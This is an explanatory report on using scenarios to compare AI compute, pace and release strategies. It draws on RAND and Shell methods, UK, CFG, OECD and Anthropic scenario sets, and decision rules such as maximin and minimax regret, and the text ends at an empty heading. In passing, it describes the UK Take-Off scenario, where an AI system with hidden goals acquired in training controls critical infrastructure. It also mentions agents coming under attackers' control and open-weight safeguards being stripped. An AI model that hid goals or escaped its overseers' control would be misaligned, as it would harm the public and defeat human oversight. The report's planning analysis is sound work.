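# Using scenarios to compare AI development and deployment strategies

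## What is a scenario-based evaluation?

A scenario-based evaluation compares plans by examining how each would turn out in the same set of possible futures. Military planners and oil companies developed the method in the second half of the twentieth century for decisions that take years to carry out and are hard to reverse. AI companies now face such decisions. They commit money to chips and data centres before they know how good their next models will be, how many customers will pay for them, or what governments will allow.

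Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In early 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how he decides how much computing power ("compute") to buy. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to choose in 2026 how much compute the company would have at the end of 2027. If the tenfold growth continued, revenue by then would be $1 trillion a year, and he could in principle commit to spending that much. But if he did and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If he bought too little, the company would have to turn customers away. Amodei chose to buy enough compute for strong growth,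 but not enough to meet all the demand if revenue kept growing tenfold.

### Strategies, futures and results

Amodei's problem has the three parts that every scenario-based evaluation needs. A strategy is a course of action that the decision-maker controls, here the size of the order. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans and not to predict the future. An outcome measure is the quantity or rating used to judge how well a strategy does in a scenario. Together they form a table with strategies as rows, scenarios as columns and results in the cells.

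Amodei gave enough stylised numbers to fill one in. He imagined a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of that compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, the other half trains new models, and the company makes $50 billion in profit. The annual profits below assume that these proportions hold at any size, that the company always keeps at least half its compute for training, and that customers' demand at the end of 2027 takes one of three values.

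| Compute order per year | Tenfold growth continues (demand $1 trillion) | Growth slows to fivefold (demand $250 billion) | Tenfold growth comes a year late (demand $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | +$50 billion | +$50 billion | 0 |
| $300 billion | +$150 billion | −$50 billion | −$200 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | −$750 billion | −$900 billion |

The $300 billion order, for example, can serve up to $450 billion of demand. If growth slows to fivefold, demand is only $250 billion and the company loses $50 billion. These are illustrative figures, not Anthropic's accounts, but they reproduce Amodei's worry that the trillion-dollar order would be ruinous if growth fell short at all.

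The best strategy in the table also depends on the outcome measure. The trillion-dollar order is never the most profitable, even in the future where growth continues, because the company then earns a trillion dollars and spends a trillion. But in that same future it leaves the most compute for training the next model, about $667 billion worth, against $150 billion for the middle order. A lender and a research director could therefore accept every number in the table and still want different orders. Choosing a strategy also requires a rule for weighing the futures against each other, such as keeping regret small, where regret is how far a strategy falls short of the best one available in each future.

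Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute in California, set out the same parts in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They list the levers decision-makers can pull, the uncertainties outside their control and the measures of success, and add the relationships that connect these three. A table tends to hide the relationships. The main one in the table above is the assumption that a dollar of compute spent on customers supports three dollars of revenue, and if that is wrong, so are most of the cells.

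### Scenarios, forecasts and sensitivity tests

A forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen, often with a probability, and later events can show it to be wrong. A scenario describes a possible future without predicting it. The futures in the three columns above cannot all come true, and an analyst may include one she thinks unlikely to see how the plan would perform in it.

Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, gave the classic argument for planning this way. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) observed that forecasts are right more often than not, and he thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they go wrong at turning points, when a whole strategy may become obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in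 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack wanted managers to treat uncertainty as a permanent feature of their business and include it in their reasoning, because he did not think better forecasters would solve the problem.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome on the assumption that a stated scenario or event occurs. For example, someone who forecasts that "if chip deliveries halve next year, this company will miss its revenue target" is predicting the effect of a chip shortage without saying how likely a shortage is. Anybody who fills in a cell of the table is making a conditional forecast, so scenario-based evaluation still requires evaluators to predict how the plan would fare in each future, but not which future will arrive.

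A sensitivity test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The table above is a sensitivity test, since its columns differ only in revenue. According to Future Screening (2015), a blog that summarises a study of Wack's private papers, he thought little of such tests because a single variable never moves alone in the real world. A proper scenario would have to explain why growth slowed. If chips ran short, part of the company's own order would arrive late and its rivals would be in the same trouble. If a serious security incident frightened customers away, chips would be plentiful and the company would be paying for data centres it could not fill. Revenue might be $250 billion in both scenarios, but the same order would leave the company in quite different positions.

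### Why analysts often decline to give probabilities

The standard method of decision analysis is to attach a probability to each column, work out the average result for each row and choose the row with the highest average. Lempert and his co-authors grant that this is the only logically consistent way to decide where its assumptions hold, but they object that the assumptions often fail. They use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how actions lead to results, how probable the various futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

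Suppose the only possible futures in the table were tenfold and fivefold growth. The $300 billion order would then have the higher average profit if the chance of tenfold growth were above 50%, and the $100 billion order if it were below. Two sensible people who put that chance at 55% and 45% would therefore place orders $200 billion apart, and no existing record could settle which of them is right.

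RAND's researchers give two further reasons for caution. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so consulting more experts does not solve the problem. And when a decision involves many parties, each can pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. The researchers had climate policy in mind, but a chip supplier and a safety campaigner could do the same with the probability of an AI boom.

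A compute order is a fair case of deep uncertainty, even though it looks only a year or two ahead. The RAND argument concerns decisions that reach decades ahead, and RAND accepts that probabilities work for many short-term problems, where there is a solid basis for estimating them. Compute orders lack that basis. The growth that Amodei was extrapolating had lasted only a few years, and he said his hunch about when very powerful AI would arrive might be off by a year or two, which is about the size of error that bankrupts the company in his example. Anyone who places an order still has to bet on something. An executive who buys for fivefold growth has decided that tenfold growth isn't worth fully preparing for, whether or not she gives it a probability. Leaving probabilities out of the table makes that judgement hers, and others can question it.

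### From Kahn to robust decision-making

The word "scenario" came to planning from theatre and cinema. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND after the Second World War, wrote hypothetical stories about how a nuclear war might start and escalate. According to the history retold in *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized making up a story rather than forecasting. He later founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* advises making scenarios plausible without limiting them to the most probable cases, since much of real history would have seemed implausible beforehand.

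Wack applied the idea in business. His early attempts at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to produce four scenarios. Managers found nothing in them they could act on. A later set of four scenarios for the whole Shell group met the same response, although they were internally consistent and covered a wide range.

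It helped to separate what was truly uncertain from what past events had already settled, which Wack called predetermined elements. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. For oil, Shell's planners studied the producers one at a time. Iran's reserves would begin to fall after about five years under every scenario, so Iran would sooner or later stop expanding its output and try to raise the price. When the oil crisis came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about such an event, though not about its date. The story is famous, but much of it comes from the man who ran the unit, and it cannot show how Shell would have fared without him. Harvard Business Review (2013), looking back on Shell's scenarios, argued that they had never really been about prediction.

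AI also has predetermined elements. If a data centre takes a year or two to build, most of the compute developers will have next year depends on orders they have already placed, so a scenario in which capacity unexpectedly doubles within six months is not worth including.

Lempert and his colleagues admired this tradition but found two faults in it. First, any choice of three or four stories to represent the whole future is arbitrary. They noted that the UN climate panel's forty emissions scenarios, which were written by consensus, included no deeply unpleasant future. Second, scenario planners had no systematic way to compare policies once the stories were written, which the table of strategies and futures provides. Their method uses a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures, run the candidate strategies through them, and search for futures in which a promising strategy fails.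 The goal is a robust strategy, one that does acceptably in many scenarios though it may be best in none. They tried the method on global sustainable development and rejected one candidate after another. The remaining strategy set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted policy every year to reach them, unless the cost grew too high. It did well against its rivals over a wide range of futures and under four different ways of valuing the results. They then tested it against surprises invented by a panel. They presented this work as a demonstration, not as advice on the environment. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method under its current name, Robust Decision Making.

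### One word, several meanings

Scholars have never settled on a definition of "scenario". Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another scholar's verdict of "methodological chaos". Spaniol and Rowland think this complaint is overdone. They collected 77 definitions, counted the words in them, and found that most authors agree that a scenario is a possible and plausible story or description about the future and forces outside the planner's control. Most also agree that it belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in ways that matter. However, counting words only measures shared vocabulary, and people can mean different things by the same words.

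Two of the remaining differences in how people use the word "scenario" affect how one reads an evaluation. Kahn used it for a sequence of events leading out of the present. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric changed it to mean a picture of a future state, whatever steps led there. Wilson's team attached probabilities to its scenarios and Wack's did not, so the disagreement over probabilities is also old. Lempert and his co-authors use "scenario" for a future combined with a strategy, which corresponds to a single cell of the table.

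From here on, "scenario" means only the future (a column), which may include the path as well as the end state. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US climate science programme, gives a similar short definition: a description of potential future conditions developed to inform decisions under uncertainty. The strategy is kept out of the scenario because a fair comparison requires testing both plans against the same future.

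In this report, a scenario-based evaluation examines a plan that people have made. Researchers who test AI models use "scenario" in an unrelated sense, to mean a situation they write into a prompt to see how the model behaves. For instance, the model might be managing a company's email and come across evidence of fraud.

### What an AI evaluation compares

Most of the rows come from three choices that developers and governments make. The first is the scale of compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train a model and then to run it for users. The second is the pace of development, which covers how soon to train the next model and how long to test it before moving on. The third is the breadth of release. A developer can keep a model in-house, release it to small or vetted groups before everyone else, sell access to anyone, or publish it with open weights, which lets anyone download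 the model's numerical parameters and run or alter it on their own machines. Publishing open weights is close to irreversible because nobody can recall copies that other people already hold, whereas a buyer can sometimes resell or renegotiate an order for chips at a loss.

The columns differ mainly in their disruptions, meaning sudden changes outside the plan. In a supply disruption, the developer loses access to chips, electricity or data centres. In a money disruption, revenue is lower than expected or investors withdraw. In a permission disruption, a government, a court or public anger stops a company from training or releasing a model. A security disruption is a serious incident, such as the theft of a model or an attack using one. Any of these can cause another. For example, after a theft, a government may order a pause, during which the developer earns less but still has to pay for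 its data centres.

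## How are AI scenarios built, and how are their outcomes described?

Several organisations have published sets of AI scenarios that a company can use to test a compute order or a ministry can use to test a law. The factors that matter can combine in hundreds of ways, more than any planner will work through, so each set includes only a handful of combinations. The method used to choose them determines which problems a plan is tested against.

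### From a list of uncertainties to a handful of futures

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The office built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It began by listing critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course nobody knows. The five it listed were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, the office wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. These outcomes can combine in 32 ways. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team wrote these up as full stories. The final selection depended considerably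 on this vote, since 13 combinations allow 1,287 different sets of five.

Comparing outcomes two at a time comes from general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that are hard to quantify. It saves a lot of work. With five uncertainties that each have two possible outcomes, an analyst who decides that one pair of outcomes cannot coexist removes eight of the 32 possible futures, one for each combination of the other three uncertainties. With nine such uncertainties, the analyst judges 144 pairs of outcomes instead of 512 futures.

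*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, came out of an exercise of that larger size. The researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Two of the questions are whether the leading developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether anybody can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations. The nine questions give 512 possible futures. CFG explains four combinations of answers that it ruled out, and removing only those leaves 210 futures. The team narrowed these to about ten by grouping similar futures and considering which ones policymakers most needed to see. After comments from outside experts, it published five scenarios with two endings each.

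CFG presents its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) along two axes. One runs from gradual progress to rapid progress driven by automated AI research, and the other from many competing developers to a single dominant one. The axes give only four combinations, so they orient readers but did not generate the set. Plateau has two endings, which share one story until 2027, when a leading company stakes its future on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In the first ending, the run disappoints, AI shares plunge, and cheap, modest tools spread through daily life. In the second, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, and outsiders strip out its safeguards within months. Criminals then use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and town halls.

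Some of CFG's exclusions are open to dispute. It ruled out any future with an escalating AI race between the US and China but no automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become a national-security priority without such automation. The Government Office for Science also used morphological analysis but kept a similar combination. In its 2026 scenario Open Frontier, AI progress slows and AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. The world still splits into American and Chinese spheres, and export controls and conflict in East Asia restrict the supply of chips.

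CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, although it thought them plausible. It explained that futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and that it wanted to limit the number of futures. (The shorthand beside this rule gives the opposite pairing, so the written explanation is the better guide.) This is reasonable if the aim is to prepare regulators for trouble. But a developer that used the CFG set to decide whether to publish a powerful model's weights would find large-scale misuse in every future where such models circulate, because CFG had removed the others.

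### One scenario in full

In its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 5 mark the limits of what the office thinks is plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than today's, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use.

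The Slow Burn scenario scores 1 for capability. Progress slows after 2028 because compute and good data on specialised work are scarce and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts on tasks where a computer can check the answer. People remain better at open-ended work such as negotiating and setting goals.

Distribution and model access scores 3. A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in the UK, and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies survive and the country avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered. Developers now compete on price and put more effort into selling existing models than into building better ones, which favours China because of its energy supply and factories. Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones.

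Security scores 4. Agents sometimes delete emails or come under attackers' control, and AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, but defences generally keep up. Cuts in investment have held back safety research. Adoption scores 1. People use AI widely, but unreliability, legal liability and public opposition keep them from giving it much access or autonomy. Labour displacement also scores 1, since job losses fall mainly on junior staff who do routine work. Global cooperation scores 3. Governments use trade controls to restrict each other's access to AI inputs, and strong cyber defences stop frequent attacks from escalating.

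The following scores for all five scenarios come from the headings of the narrative. The office also published a written description of each scenario's chart, which does not always match the headings. For Slow Burn, the description puts security at around 5 and labour displacement just above 0, which is below the bottom of the scale.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
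|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and in both, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The office therefore doesn't assume that capability alone determines what happens to society. In Take-Off, the leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training and already controls critical systems.

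Slow Burn would be a useful test for the compute buyer in the previous section, since a data centre ordered in 2026 would open shortly before the 2028 correction. But the narrative gives no figure for how far AI revenue or the price of compute falls, so a planner would have to assume one to estimate the loss on a $300 billion order.

### Describing capability in more detail

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper focuses on one uncertainty, how capable the best AI systems will be by 2030. It describes four classes of future, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and rates each on nine capability indicators. The OECD derived the indicators from human psychology with the help of more than 50 outside experts. Each has five levels, and level 5 means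 roughly human performance.

| Indicator | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
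| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Longest software task AI finishes half the time | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over a month |

The "stalls" column repeats the OECD's scores for the best systems of late 2024. Metacognition is a system's ability to check its own reasoning and detect gaps in its knowledge. The last row measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them.

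The task lengths come from extending a trend. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found that this length doubled about every seven months for software tasks. Hobbs and colleagues kept that pace for "continues". They made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before for "slows", and 10% less time for "accelerates". Over five years, a constant seven months allows between eight and nine doublings, which multiplies the task length by about 380. The slowing rule allows just under five doublings and a multiple of about 28. The accelerating rule allows more than 18 doublings, and if it ran for ten months longer it would produce infinitely many. The trend can therefore illustrate a scenario only over a limited period, and the paper sensibly reports "over a month" for "accelerates" instead of the enormous number the rule gives.

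The OECD paper's "stalls" scenario doubles the current task length, with no further growth through 2030. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper appeared, which is already three times the 2030 length in that scenario.

The four main profiles assume that the different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Eight variants, two for each class, cover cases where they do not. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "continues", systems reason and create well but cannot durably learn anything beyond their training data, so memory scores 3 instead of 4, and problem solving and social skills also drop a level. "Digital-Only AI" keeps the strong reasoning but is poor at seeing and handling objects. The others are a narrow tool, simple agents, simple robots, a socially limited AI,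 artificial general intelligence (human level on all nine indicators) and superintelligence. The variants matter for release plans because they suit different uses. For example, a developer could sell Forgetful AI as a tool for self-contained jobs, but it would not suit a customer who wanted a digital employee that learns the business.

### Putting numbers on the outcome

A company cannot work out from an adoption score of 3 how much its customers will produce or pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, starts from assumptions about AI and calculates what would happen to the American economy by 2030.

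These scenarios model the economy as a very large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. AI gradually shifts more tasks to machines, but only in office, professional, managerial and sales jobs. Displaced workers have to look for work in other occupations, which takes time, and they count as unemployed while they search. Machines and data centres also cost money, so part of the gain from automation goes to their owners.

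The effect on total output depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The scenarios use a value of 0.5, which makes output Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ), where yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and ωᵢ is that task's initial share of spending. In an economy with two tasks of equal weight, if AI made the first available without limit while people went on doing the same amount of the second, output would double and then stop rising because the second task would limit it. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one, and a higher value would let AI raise output further.

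In this model a scenario is a path for five inputs:

- how many tasks AI can affect
- how widely people use it for them
- how much it gains on each task
- how much of its use replaces workers instead of helping them
- how many new human tasks appear for each automated one

Two further inputs describe labour market frictions, such as the difficulty of changing occupation. The paper sets out three scenarios. Anthropic's web page *What will our economic future look like?* describes them in words and lets readers enter their own assumptions.

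In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet did and arrives gradually. In the substantial one, AI can do half of knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. In the extreme one, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks, does nearly all of them autonomously, creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people, and spreads quickly. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports the shares of tasks and the unemployment rates below.

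| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks for which people use AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (about 60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | little changed | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

Wider use explains only part of the difference in GDP between the scenarios. The GDP gain per percentage point of the economy's tasks that AI takes on is about 0.4% in the modest scenario, 0.7% in the substantial one, and 1% in the extreme one. The larger scenarios also assume that AI brings larger gains on each task and replaces people more often, so a reader can accept Anthropic's adoption figure and still reject its GDP figure.

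Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably need AI that improves itself, but the model does not show this happening. In all three scenarios, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by less than one per cent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research down. The paper calls this a likely lower bound and acknowledges that its model cannot produce the explosive growth that some other models do. Self-improvement is therefore an assumption about how capable AI becomes, from which the model calculates the effects on jobs and income. The 32.4% figure is not evidence for or against that assumption.

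Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is estimating. It asked outside economists for comments on the draft, not for endorsement of its conclusions, and it published some of their unresolved objections. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Several wanted Anthropic to state more clearly that the model leaves out the extra demand created by building data centres.

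### What the sets leave out

The UK set excludes anything the British government might do in response to AI, so that officials can test British policies against it. This follows the rule that a strategy should not be part of the scenario that tests it. The set does include everyone else's actions. In Take-Off, the leading American developers have joined a partnership with their government, which gets the newest systems first. Close intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. The main developers have stopped publishing open weights. A British official could test a law against this future, but an American developer could not use it as written to test a staged release, because the scenario already includes a release plan.

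CFG's scenarios pose the same difficulty for compute. Each assumes a growth rate for the largest training run, starting at 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. A policymaker can treat that rate as an outside condition, but it is exactly what the company paying for the training run has to decide. A developer using these scenarios would have to replace the growth rate with the factors that limit it, such as the supply of chips or investors' willingness to fund the run.

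CFG had considered several of those limits but removed them from its core list. It wanted factors that were independent of one another, so it dropped those it judged too far back in the chain of causes, including a global recession, a shortage of AI chips, a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chip supplies, weak security at AI companies and a public backlash. These are the disruptions that would most worry a developer. The filter suits CFG's purpose, since a recession matters to its story mainly by slowing AI research, which is already on the list. Some of the excluded factors still appear as events in the stories. For instance, an invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of compute in the ending called Hot War. But a planner can't remove the invasion and rerun the rest of the story to see how much of the damage it caused.

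Korinek and colleagues give precise numbers, which the other sets of scenarios lack, but they leave out business cycles, disruption in financial markets and catastrophic risks, and they don't separate compute from other kinds of capital. Anthropic also lists policy responses among the omissions. The UK scenarios include a market crash but give no figures for it, so estimating how a crash would affect a large compute order requires combining them with work like the Anthropic scenarios, which have figures but don't include a crash.

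None of the four sets gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope, Korinek and colleagues attach none, and CFG considered adding them but decided against it. In the summary of an expert meeting, the OECD (2025) recorded an early proposal to define mutually exclusive capability scenarios and assess how likely each one was, but the published paper says the uncertainties make this too difficult. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected by 2030, the answers were in line with the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but every expert thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

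Assigning probabilities that add up to 100% also requires scenarios that do not overlap and that together cover every possible future. The UK office says that the real future will mix elements of its scenarios and may move from one to another. Hobbs and colleagues say that theirs do not cover every plausible path, and that progress might run fast until 2027 and then stop. Giving each of the five UK scenarios a 20% chance would wrongly treat them as separate futures. It would be more sensible to put a probability on a single checkable statement, such as an answer to CFG's question about whether one developer is a year ahead.

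### Why scores cannot be added up

The UK and OECD scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is more than a 3 and a 3 is more than a 2, but nobody has established that the two steps are the same size. Anyone who adds or averages the scores is implicitly assuming that they are.

The totals for the UK scenarios can be misleading. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both add up to 18, but in the first, AI systems are mostly safe and many people lose their jobs, while in the second, a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure. The totals mislead partly because a high score is good for security but bad for labour displacement. Reversing the labour displacement scale would fix that, but adding the scores would still treat a step on that scale as equal to a step on the security scale, and the office never claims that they are equal.

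The problem remains with the OECD indicators, even though they all run in the same direction. Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI each total 30 across the nine indicators. If the step from level 3 to level 4 is twice as large as the others, so that the five levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, Digital-Only AI leads by 35 to 34. If the step from level 2 to level 3 is twice as large instead, so that the levels are worth 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, Forgetful AI leads by 38 to 37. Both sets of values keep the levels in order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either set, so we can't tell from these numbers which system is more capable overall.

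Ordinal scores do support some comparisons. Readers can use them to see that AI is better at problem solving when progress continues than when it slows, or to list the futures in which security scores 4 or higher. They can also rank one profile ahead of another if it scores at least as high on every indicator and higher on at least one. By this test, "continues" is ahead of "slows", but neither Forgetful AI nor Digital-Only AI is ahead of the other.

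Dollar amounts are measured in equal steps, so an analyst can subtract one GDP figure from another, or average profits across futures if she has probabilities for them. This is the main advantage of a modelled outcome. But the decimal place in 32.4% comes from the model's arithmetic and doesn't show that its assumptions are accurate.

### Checking a set for diversity

Scenarios that look varied can still test a plan against much the same world several times. In the UK set, each of the six uncertainties scores 1 in at least one scenario and 5 in another, so the set covers both ends of every scale. Every pair of scenarios also differs on at least five of the six uncertainties. The scores are ordinal, so this check counts the differences without measuring their size. By both checks, the experts varied the five scenarios well.

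The UK scenarios leave out some combinations of scores. In every scenario where capability is 3 or more, adoption is 4 or 5. The office says it generally assumed that better AI would find more users, and accepts that this may not hold if law, cost or public distrust keeps people away. Leaving out slow adoption of capable AI is a serious omission for a developer, because the buyer of the trillion-dollar order would go bankrupt if the models worked but customers came late. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, meaning control has already failed, so the set cannot show how a strategy of very fast development would do if progress were rapid and safety research kept up. The set also has no future in which capability stops improving, though "Stalls" in the OECD paper and, roughly, CFG's Plateau cover that case.

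A weakness of the OECD's four main futures is that they differ only in how capable AI becomes. They are scored on nine indicators, and no score falls at any step from "stalls" to "accelerates". Almost all the variety comes from the eight variants.

Whether scenarios lead to different choices matters more than how much their descriptions differ. CFG applied a version of this test when it merged its futures. If changing a factor did not alter what a policymaker would need to decide, CFG folded the variation into another scenario. The same test works on the compute table in the previous section. When growth slows to fivefold, the $100 billion order does best, followed by the $300 billion order and then the trillion-dollar order. The ranking is the same when tenfold growth comes a year late. The two columns differ in how much money the company loses, which matters to a lender, but the second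 adds little to the choice between the three orders. Replacing it with the chip shortage from that section would be more useful to the buyer.

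## How is a strategy scored across several futures?

An evaluator scores each strategy in each future, then applies a rule to those scores to choose a strategy. Several reasonable rules exist, and they often favour different strategies even when everyone accepts the same scores.

In this invented example, a developer has trained a new model and can release it widely, release it in stages that start with vetted groups, or keep it for internal use. The evaluator considers three futures: steady progress, a serious misuse incident, and a cut in the supply of chips. Each score combines the money earned, the benefit to users and the harm done, and higher is better.

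| Strategy | Steady progress | Misuse incident | Chip supply cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Staged release | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Internal use only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Four decision rules

In the formulas below, uᵢⱼ is the score of strategy i in future j, pⱼ is the weight the evaluator gives to future j, and Mⱼ is the best score any strategy gets in future j. The expected-value row uses equal weights, and the last row uses a minimum acceptable score, t, of 5.

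| Rule | Choose the strategy with | Wide | Staged | Internal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the highest Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ | 5.33 | 5 | 5 | Wide |
| Maximin | the highest minⱼ uᵢⱼ | 0 | 4 | 5 | Internal |
| Minimax regret | the lowest maxⱼ (Mⱼ − uᵢⱼ) | 5 | 3 | 5 | Staged |
| Satisficing | the most futures in which uᵢⱼ ≥ t | 2 | 1 | 3 | Internal |

Expected value is the average of the scores in a row, weighted by the probability of each future. Maximin compares only the worst score in each row. This guards against disaster, but a developer following maximin would keep the model in-house even if wide release scored 1,000 under steady progress.

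A strategy's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score in that future. The best scores are 10, 5 and 6, so the regrets are 0, 5 and 0 for wide release; 3, 1 and 2 for staged release; and 5, 0 and 1 for internal use. Staged release is not the best choice in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for each of the others.

Satisficing, or settling for good enough, means counting the futures in which a strategy reaches a minimum score. The result depends heavily on that minimum. With a minimum of 4, staged release and internal use tie with three futures each. With a minimum of 6, wide release leads with two. An evaluator who sets the minimum after seeing the scores can often choose the winner. RAND's researchers often apply the same count to regrets. If a regret of 3 or less is acceptable, staged release passes in all three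 futures and the other strategies each pass in two.

The expected-value result depends on the weights. Suppose the incident has weight p and the other two futures share the rest equally. Wide release then averages 8(1 − p), staged release averages 5.5 − 1.5p, and internal use always averages 5. Wide release has the highest average when p is below 0.375, and internal use does when p is above it. Staged release never has the highest average under this split, but it can if the chip cut is unlikely. For example, with half the weight on steady progress and half on the incident, staged release averages 5.5 and the other two strategies each average 5.

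Expected value and regret add and subtract scores, so they do not suit ordinal ratings such as those of the Government Office for Science. Maximin and satisficing are safer because they need only a ranking on one common scale.

A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice among the others, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the developer also considers publishing the model's weights, which would score 13 under steady progress, −2 after an incident and 1 in a chip cut. The largest regrets become 5 for wide release, 6 for staged release, 8 for internal use and 7 for open weights. The developer should now release widely instead of in stages, although neither plan's scores have changed.

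### Where the scores come from

Evaluators can fill in a table by asking experts to rate each outcome, by collecting conditional forecasts, or by running a model. Ratings are quick and can cover outcomes that are hard to measure, such as public trust, but two experts may mean different things by a 4. A conditional forecast predicts something measurable, so evaluators can later check it if its condition is met. A model calculates results from explicit assumptions, as Korinek and colleagues' economic model does, and can cover thousands of futures with little extra effort.

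Models can be useful for this purpose even if they predict poorly. RAND had invested heavily in computer simulations of combat by 1982, when a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how insight from an untrustworthy model could be useful. RAND's planners later answered that a model can show which assumptions a plan depends on. A British commander could have used one to ask which forces would cope with the widest range of possible battles, without knowing which battle would happen.

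### A panel's forecasts under three speeds of progress

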